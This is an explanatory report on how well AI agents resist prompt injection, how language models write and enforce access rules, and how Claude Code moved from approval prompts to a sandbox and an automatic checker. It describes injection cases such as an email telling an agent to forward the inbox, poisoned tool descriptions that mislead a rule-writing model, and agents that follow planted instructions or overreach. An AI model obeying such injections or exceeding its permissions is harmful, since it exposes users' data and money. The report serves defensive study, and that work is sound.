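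Competition entrants are more determined than most people who plant injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases. That search and data from two internet-scanning services yielded 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. Many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content, detect AI bots or improve their reputation. The most common template was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

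The researchers gave 13 models the same 100 injections, with each page in four formats, and asked for a summary:

| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Small models did worst, particularly on pages reduced to plain text, where they followed 8.0% of injections. Medium models did better than large ones, so resistance did not improve steadily with size. Some injections failed only because the model produced no summary, usually because the page was too long for it. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

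This test asks models to write a summary, which involves no tools, so it measures only whether an injection distracts them. Attackers usually want more than that. The test is good evidence that moderately capable models ignore most crude injections, which their writers may never have tried on a model. Capability helped less against the more carefully designed attacks in the competition and INFUSE.

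### Training aimed at robustness

Developers usually make a model more capable and train it against attacks at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Comparing models within one generation helps a little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three versions, with Sol the most capable and Luna the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. If the three had similar robustness training, greater capability didn't make them more resistant to these attacks.

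OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its next-generation model had a failure rate of 0.21% on indirect attacks, 18 times lower than Sol's. OpenAI credits adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red searches for injections that work and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of training from that of capability. But the pattern among the GPT-5.6 models suggests that training accounts for most of the gain.

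System cards give several such comparisons:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Browser attacks, no safeguards | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Claude Opus 4.8: 31.5% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |

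Astra's 18-fold improvement was measured on attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used to train Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. Even that figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because Gray Swan took the attacks from its competitions and had shared data from the first competition with the companies whose models took part.

The browser figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the coding figures from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Progress was uneven. In that card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two earlier models. A review of the next release, *Claude Fable 5.1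 and Mythos 5.1*, reports another improvement against indirect injection, but also that Mythos 5.1 was relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, like the one in the restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT in 2025.

A company's own description of its training is a weak guide to how its model will compare with others. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presents Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family to date, and Google said training on adversarial data had significantly strengthened it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then did worst in the competition. This result is consistent with Google's claims because Google was comparing the model with older Gemini models, and the competition excluded Google's other layers of defence. Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, 16% worked on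 it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Resistance to prompt injection can vary far more between developers than it seems to vary with capability. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested injections that imitate the markers separating a developer's instructions from other text. When the attacker's text was inserted unchanged, GPT-4.1 mini abandoned its task in 96% of trials, the older GPT-4o mini in 68% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Haiku is a small model, so its resistance probably comes from how Anthropic trained it. The test covered only four models, none working as agents.

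### Attacks that the training may not cover

A model trained to resist example attacks may learn to resist only similar ones. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tests this by changing the attacker's goal. In standard AgentDojo attacks, the goal is fixed regardless of the user's request. In the new attacks, the goal is close to the user's task but is either an incorrect result or a harmful one. The table shows attack success on the first attempt, counting only runs in which the agent reached the planted text.

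| Model | Fixed goal | Incorrect result near the task | Harmful result near the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 look equally safe against attacks with fixed goals, but Sol fails four times as often when the attack seeks an incorrect result close to the assigned task. Its failure rate on these attacks rises to 32.4% within three attempts. It is encouraging that the models resisted harmful goals better than attempts to produce incorrect results, although errors such as a wrong figure in an invoice can also be expensive.

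Models can lose much more of their resistance in an unfamiliar setting. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), coding agents controlling robot arms encountered instructions planted in emails, supplier updates and device driver output. These injections succeeded 82% to 91% of the time across five combinations of model and reasoning effort, some with GPT-6-generation models. No agent refused or asked for confirmation. The paper's explanation is that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task, which resembles what happened with GPT-5 in INFUSE. GrantBox's injections, each with a plausible reason, had similarly high success rates against agents connected to real tools.

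### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The strongest evidence that models can resist prompt injection comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic published the results in its August 2026 announcement making automatic checks the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in a good outcome.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful injection would cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. It ran each one ten times on every model, in the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

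| Model | Automatic checks | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | On | 0 of 720 on each | 0% |
| The same three models | Off | 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The checks stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost no attacks would have worked on the Claude models even without the checks. In this case, the models' own resistance reduced the need for a separate safeguard against injection, as optimists about capability would expect.

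Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand, so it couldn't have trained its models on them. But Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models in the table. It is hard to know which company this favoured. It may have favoured OpenAI, because the attacks could exploit weaknesses that all Claude models share. Or it may have favoured Anthropic, which could have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models, while OpenAI had no reason to work on them. Either way, the test only measures how the models handle attacks developed against a different model. Attacks adapted to their target can succeed where fixed ones fail. The defence MELON, for example, looked almost perfect against fixed attacks until attackers could adapt to it.

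Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection and left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. About a week before Anthropic published, OpenAI released a new version of its automatic checks, which could change the Codex figures.

Measured success rates depend heavily on the attacks used. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests in May 2026, 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards. Two months later, Trajectory Labs measured an average success rate of 0.09% on the newest Claude models. Better models may explain part of this, but a 350-fold difference in two months is much easier to explain if the attacks in the browser tests were stronger or better fitted to their target.

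### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Even if there were no doubts about the attacks, the true success rate could be above zero despite no successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were all independent, a true rate of 0.42% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.4%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

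The attempts were not independent, however, because each scenario ran ten times. An attack that fails once on a given model will probably fail again, so the tenth run adds much less information than the first. If all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 4.1%. The proper limit lies between these two figures, depending on how similar the results are within each scenario. Testing three Claude models doesn't solve the problem, since all of them faced the same 72 scenarios.

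These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Real attackers don't choose from Trajectory Labs's list, and repeating the test more times wouldn't show how a model handles kinds of attack that aren't on it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

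P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at a rate of p = 0.5% in the competition, so the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200 = 0.63. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
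| 0.09% | 1% | 16% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The formula tends to overstate the danger because attempts against a single target aren't independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a constant 0.5% success rate, they should have beaten it in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Some scenarios were much easier than others, and successes were concentrated in those.

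The blog SuperAlign reproduces figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a desktop by mouse and keyboard without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. As a coding agent with a limited set of terminal tools, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. Whether a model is safe enough therefore depends partly on the tools it uses.

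The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers can buy access to the same model, try thousands of injections in private and send the victim only the one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The victim would then face a single attempt with a success rate of perhaps 50%, and the log would contain none of the failed attempts that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre hopes will expose attackers. Private practice is less useful if the attacker doesn't know the victim's tools and instructions, which competition participants could largely see.

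### Which safeguards a deployer could drop

Suppose an agent meets one competent injection a day. Attackers would succeed about 69 times a year at a success rate of 19.03%, 21 times a year at 5.83%, and once every three years at 0.09%. Few owners would pay to prevent one success every three years against an assistant that can only read a calendar, but even one may be unacceptable for an agent that can make payments. At the 0.09% rate, a company with 1,000 agents would see about 330 successes a year.

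At the lowest of these rates, safeguards that only look for injections are the best candidates for removal. In the AgentDojo tests, small classifiers blocked much ordinary work and repeated checks greatly slowed tasks. If the model already resists 999 attacks in 1,000, these measures disrupt useful work every day to prevent something very rare. Warnings in the prompt are much less disruptive and may be worth keeping. In a deliberately difficult part of INFUSE, explicit instructions to ignore injections lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though they also made one of the models complete noticeably less work.

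A deployer needs a low attack success rate for its own kind of agent, not just for the model in general. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. A deployer who removed those safeguards because the model resisted attacks well as a coding agent would have left its browser agent exposed to the higher rate.

The case for removing sandboxes, narrow permissions and limits on outgoing traffic is much weaker. These safeguards limit the damage when the model fails, and they also protect against ordinary mistakes and overreach, which injection tests don't measure. Approval prompts for irreversible actions do the same, as long as people read them. A more resistant model may let a company use fewer of these safeguards for the same expected loss, but no red-teaming result shows how many fewer.

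Dropping a safeguard also creates work, because the decision holds only for the model the company tested, and resistance can get worse from one version to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that its newest models had become easier to jailbreak, or talk into giving forbidden help. OpenAI then adjusted the models. Jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection, but the setback came in models that OpenAI considers its most capable yet for cybersecurity. A company that relies on its model to resist injections would have to repeat its tests with every upgrade, or keep the old safeguards ready in case the new model does worse.

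## Evidence on models that build and run the safeguards

A company that keeps its safeguards still has to write them, adapt them to new tasks and test whether they work. Language models can now write a set of access rules in minutes for a dollar or two. The accuracy of these rules varies widely between experiments, partly because someone has to decide which rules count as correct.

### A fresh set of rules for each task

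*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and can restrict the details of the call, such as who receives a message. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules, because people couldn't write a separate set by hand for every request.

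In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a rule that allows only a search for that email.
2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes permissions to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
3. A solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old rules with the new ones. The new ones allow calls that the old ones did not, so the change needs approval.
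4. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that one recipient. This only narrows the rules, so it takes effect at once.
5. One of the emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the injection fools the rule-writing model, permission to send email would widen the rules, and the solver would hold it for approval.

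With GPT-4o as both agent and rule-writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of permissions, to represent a careless user. Most of the reduction came from the first set of rules, since attack success on AgentDojo was only 2.5% when the rules never changed. The choice of model to write the rules made a modest difference, with attack success below 5% for every model tested.

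Progent also reduces the reviewer's work, because only 6% of the rule changes widened the rules and needed a decision. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, the attack success rate fell to zero. This result assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address, but a real reviewer has to work out which addresses are malicious.

Tests by other groups support Progent's protection more clearly than its convenience. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on remembered approvals, Progent held attack success to 0.9% or less, but users had to approve legitimate actions again in each new task. In the survey of 41 defences, agents with Progent left most tasks unfinished, whereas Shi and colleagues report little loss of useful work. Shi and colleagues used a stronger model than the one used in the survey and added a few hand-written rules that always allowed common read-only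 tools, which may explain part of the difference.

### Permissions that a solver can calculate

Some rules can be written without a language model. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from OAuth, the standard that lets an app access a user's account on another service without the password. Services that use OAuth offer access in bundles, each allowing a fixed set of operations. Gmail has 10 bundles for 79 operations, and Slack has 84 for 247.

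The agent submits a plan, and a solver picks the bundles that minimise

Σ c(v) · x(v)

on condition that they cover every planned operation. Here x(v) is 1 if the solver picks bundle v and 0 if it doesn't, and c(v) is the number of operations the bundle allows. Suppose the narrowest bundle for one planned operation allows 4 operations, the narrowest for another allows 5, and a third bundle covers both and allows 6. Choosing separately for each operation would cost 9, so the solver picks the third bundle. The user then approves it once, for the session or permanently, and the software blocks anything outside it. All this adds 1% to 6% to the running time.

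Zhu and colleagues gave the same job to five language models, along with the plan and a full list of the operations each bundle allows. The table shows how many operations the models' choices allowed, as a multiple of the number the solver's answer allowed.

| Model | One operation, one app | Several operations, one app | Several operations, three apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
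| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

The solver's answers allowed about 30 operations on average, so a ratio of 1.12 means three or four unnecessary operations and 2.19 means about 36. The three commercial models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually granted too much. They granted too little mainly on Outlook, where the bundle names are misleading.

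Stronger models therefore write better permissions, and the newest ones would probably do better still. But every model did worst when the task spanned three apps. This is a rare direct sign that a safeguard becomes harder to write as access grows, at least for a language model. Asking GPT-5 also used about 50,000 extra tokens per request in the three-app tests, which cost about six cents, while the solver runs on an ordinary computer at no extra charge.

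People also build connectors that request more permissions than they need. Zhu and colleagues found six of these for ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could have changed or deleted emails, although its interface advertised only reading them.

With MiniScope, users still had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also does not check the details of a call, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

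The solver's answer also depends on a human choice, because c(v) counts operations and ignores how harmful they are. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the smallest set of permissions is unique. One sufficient set might let an agent read every calendar, and another might let it edit a single calendar. Neither set contains the other, so least privilege alone doesn't determine which to grant. Benchmarks can miss this difficulty. ToolPrivBench, for example, excludes scenarios where it is unclear which tool has more privilege.

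### Access rules written from prose and code

Companies often state their rules in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn them into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 such rules into Rego, a widely used language for access rules. They counted a result as correct if the code ran, passed style checks, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

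A single prompt produced correct code for 15.3% of the statements. A staged process raised this to 50.3%. The process extracted who may do what under which conditions, checked the names against a list of valid ones, wrote the code and returned any errors to the model for correction.

Most of the single-prompt failures were missing answers, because the model wrote code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the single prompt was correct 74.0% of the time and the staged process 90.9%. Some of the faulty code was dangerous because it ran without errors. Five of the eight statements that forbade something produced no working prohibition, and three of the five about a person's own records lost the ownership condition. Another typical error changed "the assigned nurse" to any nurse.

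Even the 50.3% figure may be too high, because the software adjusted its test requests to satisfy whatever conditions the generated rule contained, so a rule with a wrong condition could still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove that the code matches the original statement, and suggest using separate models to write the rules and the tests.

Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, do separate them. One model reads an application's code, comments and documentation and writes its access rules, and the rule language's own checking tool reports errors for the model to repair. A different model reads the same material and writes test requests with the expected answers. Mostofa and colleagues ran this on 228 real projects in three rule languages:

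| Rule language | Decisions that matched the expected answer |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2% to 99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0% to 86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3% to 80.2% |

Human reviewers checked 390 of the test requests and judged 91.5% to 96.9% of the expected answers correct. Faulty tests therefore explain less than half of the mismatches in Rego, and most of the rest probably come from errors in the rules.

Writing and testing the rules for one project took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57. At that rate, all 228 projects would take 19 hours of machine time and cost at most $360. The developers' own rules are a weak standard, because 41% to 56% of them failed the checking tool. At least 99% of the models' rules passed it. But the tool only checks that rules are well formed, and well-formed rules can grant the wrong access. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control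 Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that grants access to every folder whose name starts with "project-" when developers should see only "project-data".

Two models that read the same material can also make the same mistake. One of the projects is a bookshop where publishers may view only their own books, but a comment in the code says that a publisher called Dante may also view a book owned by William. If that comment were out of date, one model would write the exception into the rules and the other would write it into the tests, so the tests would not catch the mistake.

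### File permissions for a coding agent's sandbox

To configure a sandbox, somebody has to list the files an agent may read, change or run. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests how well models write these lists, using 120 command-line tasks and human-reviewed permission lists. Leading models often left out files the task needed and, in the same list, granted access to sensitive files it didn't need, so making them stricter or more lenient overall can't fix both errors.

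More reasoning time didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, with some granting too much and others too little. A two-step method worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then justified each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and it lowered attack success for all of them.

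In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts what access a coding task will need before it or the agent has read any of the project's files. The software uses the prediction as an upper limit for the whole task, including any work the agent hands to other agents. Text planted in the project therefore can't influence the limit, but the model has to guess without seeing the code. For a request such as "find out why the program crashes", the limit will often be too narrow for the agent to finish the job or too broad to protect much.

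### Reading the logs

*Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tests whether a model can work out a company's access rules from a log of allowed and refused requests. In five runs on a general IT log with nine rules, the model recovered an average of 91% of the rules and wrongly allowed less than 1% of the refused requests set aside for testing. A conventional method recovered 54% and wrongly allowed 9%. On a financial log, the model recovered 82%. Combining the model's proposals with those of another conventional algorithm raised recovery to 96% on the IT log and 98% on the financial log.

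One of the failures had little to do with the model's ability. The log fitted both the true rule and a broader one that covered the same 54 permitted requests, so nobody could have told from it which one the company intended.

The staff time needed to search an agent's audit log for signs of an attack or a mistake depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and a model reviewing the log misses 17% of the harmful ones. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites that miss rate for Claude Code's automatic checker on 52 overeager actions. The model would catch about 17 of the 20. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless actions, people would have to review about 1,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, that would take 33 hours a day, or the full-time work of about four people.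 A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce it to a little over three hours.

A more capable reviewer could therefore save a lot of labour even if it caught no more attacks. But at a given error rate, false alarms increase with the number of actions. A company that widens its agents' access to get more work done therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate to keep human effort constant.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

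Models can also search for security flaws in software, including the software that agents run on. To fix a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, change the code without breaking anything that depends on it, and release a new version, which users then have to install. Models can draft the repair, but someone still has to accept it. If finding flaws comes to take less work but fixing them doesn't, much of the work will shift to maintainers.

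The same can happen inside a company. If a model finds 50 gaps in the rules for an agent's sandbox, the security team has to decide whether to close each one, because doing so may also block useful work. The team is better off knowing about the gaps, particularly if attackers could find them too, but it has more work to do.

### What "pay this month's invoices" leaves open

Suppose an office assistant can read invoices, look up suppliers and make payments, and the owner of a small firm tells it to pay this month's invoices. A model could draft these rules in seconds:

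- The agent may read files in the invoices folder.
- It may pay suppliers on the approved list, using the account on file and the amount on the invoice.
- It must ask a person before any payment above $5,000.
- It may not change the supplier list.

An agent could be allowed to pay an invoice without the owner's approval only if it comes from an approved supplier with unchanged details and is below a set limit. An injection in an email could not then make the agent send money to a stranger's account, however persuasive it was. If 36 of 40 invoices meet these conditions, the owner has four payments to consider instead of 40.

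The draft also contains several decisions that the owner never made. "This month's invoices" could mean those issued this month or those due this month. The firm may be disputing one of them. The model chose $5,000 because it looked reasonable, and a dishonest supplier could split a bill to stay below it. When a supplier writes to say that its bank details have changed, the rules correctly block the payment, and somebody has to phone the supplier. The owner must also decide who can edit the supplier list. If a second agent can, the last rule protects very little. Parisel says that reviewing one permission at a time can miss this kind of combination.

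Progent's first rules would probably allow only reading, because the owner named no payees. After the agent had read the invoices, the model would propose allowing the payments, and the solver would correctly report that this widens the agent's permissions. But the solver can't check whether an invoice for $4,200 is genuine, because the payee and the amount both come from a document that an outsider sent.

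Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, propose much narrower permissions than OAuth typically grants. A request to transfer $100 to Bob would authorise only that transfer, not transfers in general. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a test of this system with 100 tasks and 634 harmful calls. Some tasks have a vague version, such as "read this file and follow the instructions", which the system is supposed to send back to the user for permission. The invoice request is vague in the same way. The owner could make it precise by listing every payee and amount, but that would mean doing most of the agent's work.

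### When the rule-writer is misled

Whoever supplies a tool also supplies its description, and the model that writes Progent's first rules sees only those descriptions and the user's request, a restriction meant to keep the rules safe from injection. In the paper that introduced Tool-Guard, Shi and colleagues (a different Shi) poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of AgentDojo's tools, with some text written to mislead Progent's rule-writer. Attack success remained relatively high. The solver can't catch an error in the first set of rules because it has no earlier set to compare them with.

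Later changes to Progent's rules are better protected. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that text planted in a tool's result might lead Progent to relax its own rules. In the May 2026 version, the solver turns any such change into a request for approval. Injections aimed at this step raised attack success only marginally, even when the software approved every request.

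A company can also write a few rules by hand that override any the model writes. A rule such as "Never pay an account that is not on the list" then applies to every task, and a person has to check it only once. This reduces flexibility, but it limits what the rule-writing model can do if it is misled.

Attackers can use the same models to revise their injections or search for gaps in the rules. Better persuasion doesn't help against an exact rule about who may receive a payment, although it might get a human to approve an exception. Defenders know the rules in full and can search for gaps before attackers do. But an attacker needs only one serious gap that the defender hasn't closed, so if searching gets easier while fixing stays slow, the attacker may benefit more.

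More capable models might also be harder to supervise in this role. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. This is less of a problem when a model writes a short rule, because people and solvers can inspect the rule however the model arrived at it. When a model reads logs or approves actions, each verdict depends on its judgement at the time, so the difficulty of oversight matters more.

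### The cost of knowing that a rule works

Researchers have paid more attention to enforcing rules than to getting them right. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found that every enforcement paper it covered assumes that a trustworthy author wrote the rules correctly. None examined what happens when an author in a hurry grants too much access because narrower rules take more work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no agreed way to evaluate authorization systems, and argues that tests should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

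Suppose a security engineer spends ten hours on a set of rules, six writing them and four deciding what they should allow and testing that they work as intended. A model that does all the writing cuts this to four hours, and improving the model's writing can't cut it further. If the company doubles the agent's access and the remaining work also doubles, the engineer needs eight hours. In the cost model, b is large for the writing and may be close to zero for some of the other work.

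Better models can also shorten the testing. Reparo's second model wrote test requests that were correct more than 90% of the time, and checking a sample of them takes an engineer far less time than writing them all. The engineer must still ask the firm's owner whether a disputed invoice should be paid.

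## Data from a deployed coding agent: from approval prompts to automatic checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some of the data on human attention that laboratory tests lack. At first it prompted users to approve nearly every change and command, and now it prompts them for very few. In between, Anthropic put the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, then had a second model handle most approvals, and it published figures at each stage. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

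### Approval prompts and how users got round them

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains that this suited developers, who can usually read a command and judge what it will do. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

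A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a perfectly attentive user might approve more than 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. According to Anthropic's August announcement, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of requests for single actions. So they do push back on some dialogs, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting the work done differently.

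To avoid the prompts, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. In addition, 62% of users had either turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

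Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar behaviour. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people who use agents. Only 3 read approval prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Such reports can't show how often approval works, since people rarely report damage that it prevented.

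The largest outside study is about a different kind of approval, the review of agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, although the typical change was no smaller. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers might have been learning that the agents' code was good, but they also took 3.5 times as long to respond. The paper suggests that they had longer queues and spent less time on each change.

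### The sandbox and the 84% fall in prompts

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. When a user turns it on, the operating system confines shell commands to the project's folder and to approved network addresses. The agent asks the user for permission only when it needs to go outside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

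An engineer who previously saw 100 prompts would then see 16. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for this figure, and the May post repeats it without mentioning that it came from internal use. Other users may see a smaller drop. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands still need the usual approval unless the user chooses a setting that approves them automatically. The sandbox also doesn't cover the agent's own file tools or the external servers that provide more tools.

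Still, a sandbox is a better way to remove prompts than an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the button reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts the agent to do. A sandbox keeps the limits in place if someone has configured it correctly. But it didn't end the demand for fewer interruptions, and some users had turned off their checks by the following summer.

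### How auto mode decides

Auto mode arrived in March 2026, first on Team plans and only where an administrator had approved it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. A second model, the checker, takes over most of the approving from the user. Each action goes through these steps:

1. The software compares the action with fixed rules. Reading and searching files go ahead, as does anything the user has specifically allowed, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, including those for all Python programs, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
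2. Changes to files in the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The checker first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the verdict is to block, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers.
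5. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get round the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

In March, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached either limit, with nobody there to answer. Anthropic has since loosened this, and according to its *Permission modes*, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

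The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's arguments nor a prompt injection can influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, a checker that received the full record was worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

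Because the checker doesn't see the results of tool calls, it can't always verify the agent's choices. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job number, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The checker also treats the user's messages as authority, so it may not catch a harmful instruction that the user was tricked into pasting.

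Two more checks cover gaps in this design. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds a likely prompt injection. When the agent delegates part of the job to another agent, the checker reviews the assignment at the start and the other agent's work at the end.

### Error rates in March

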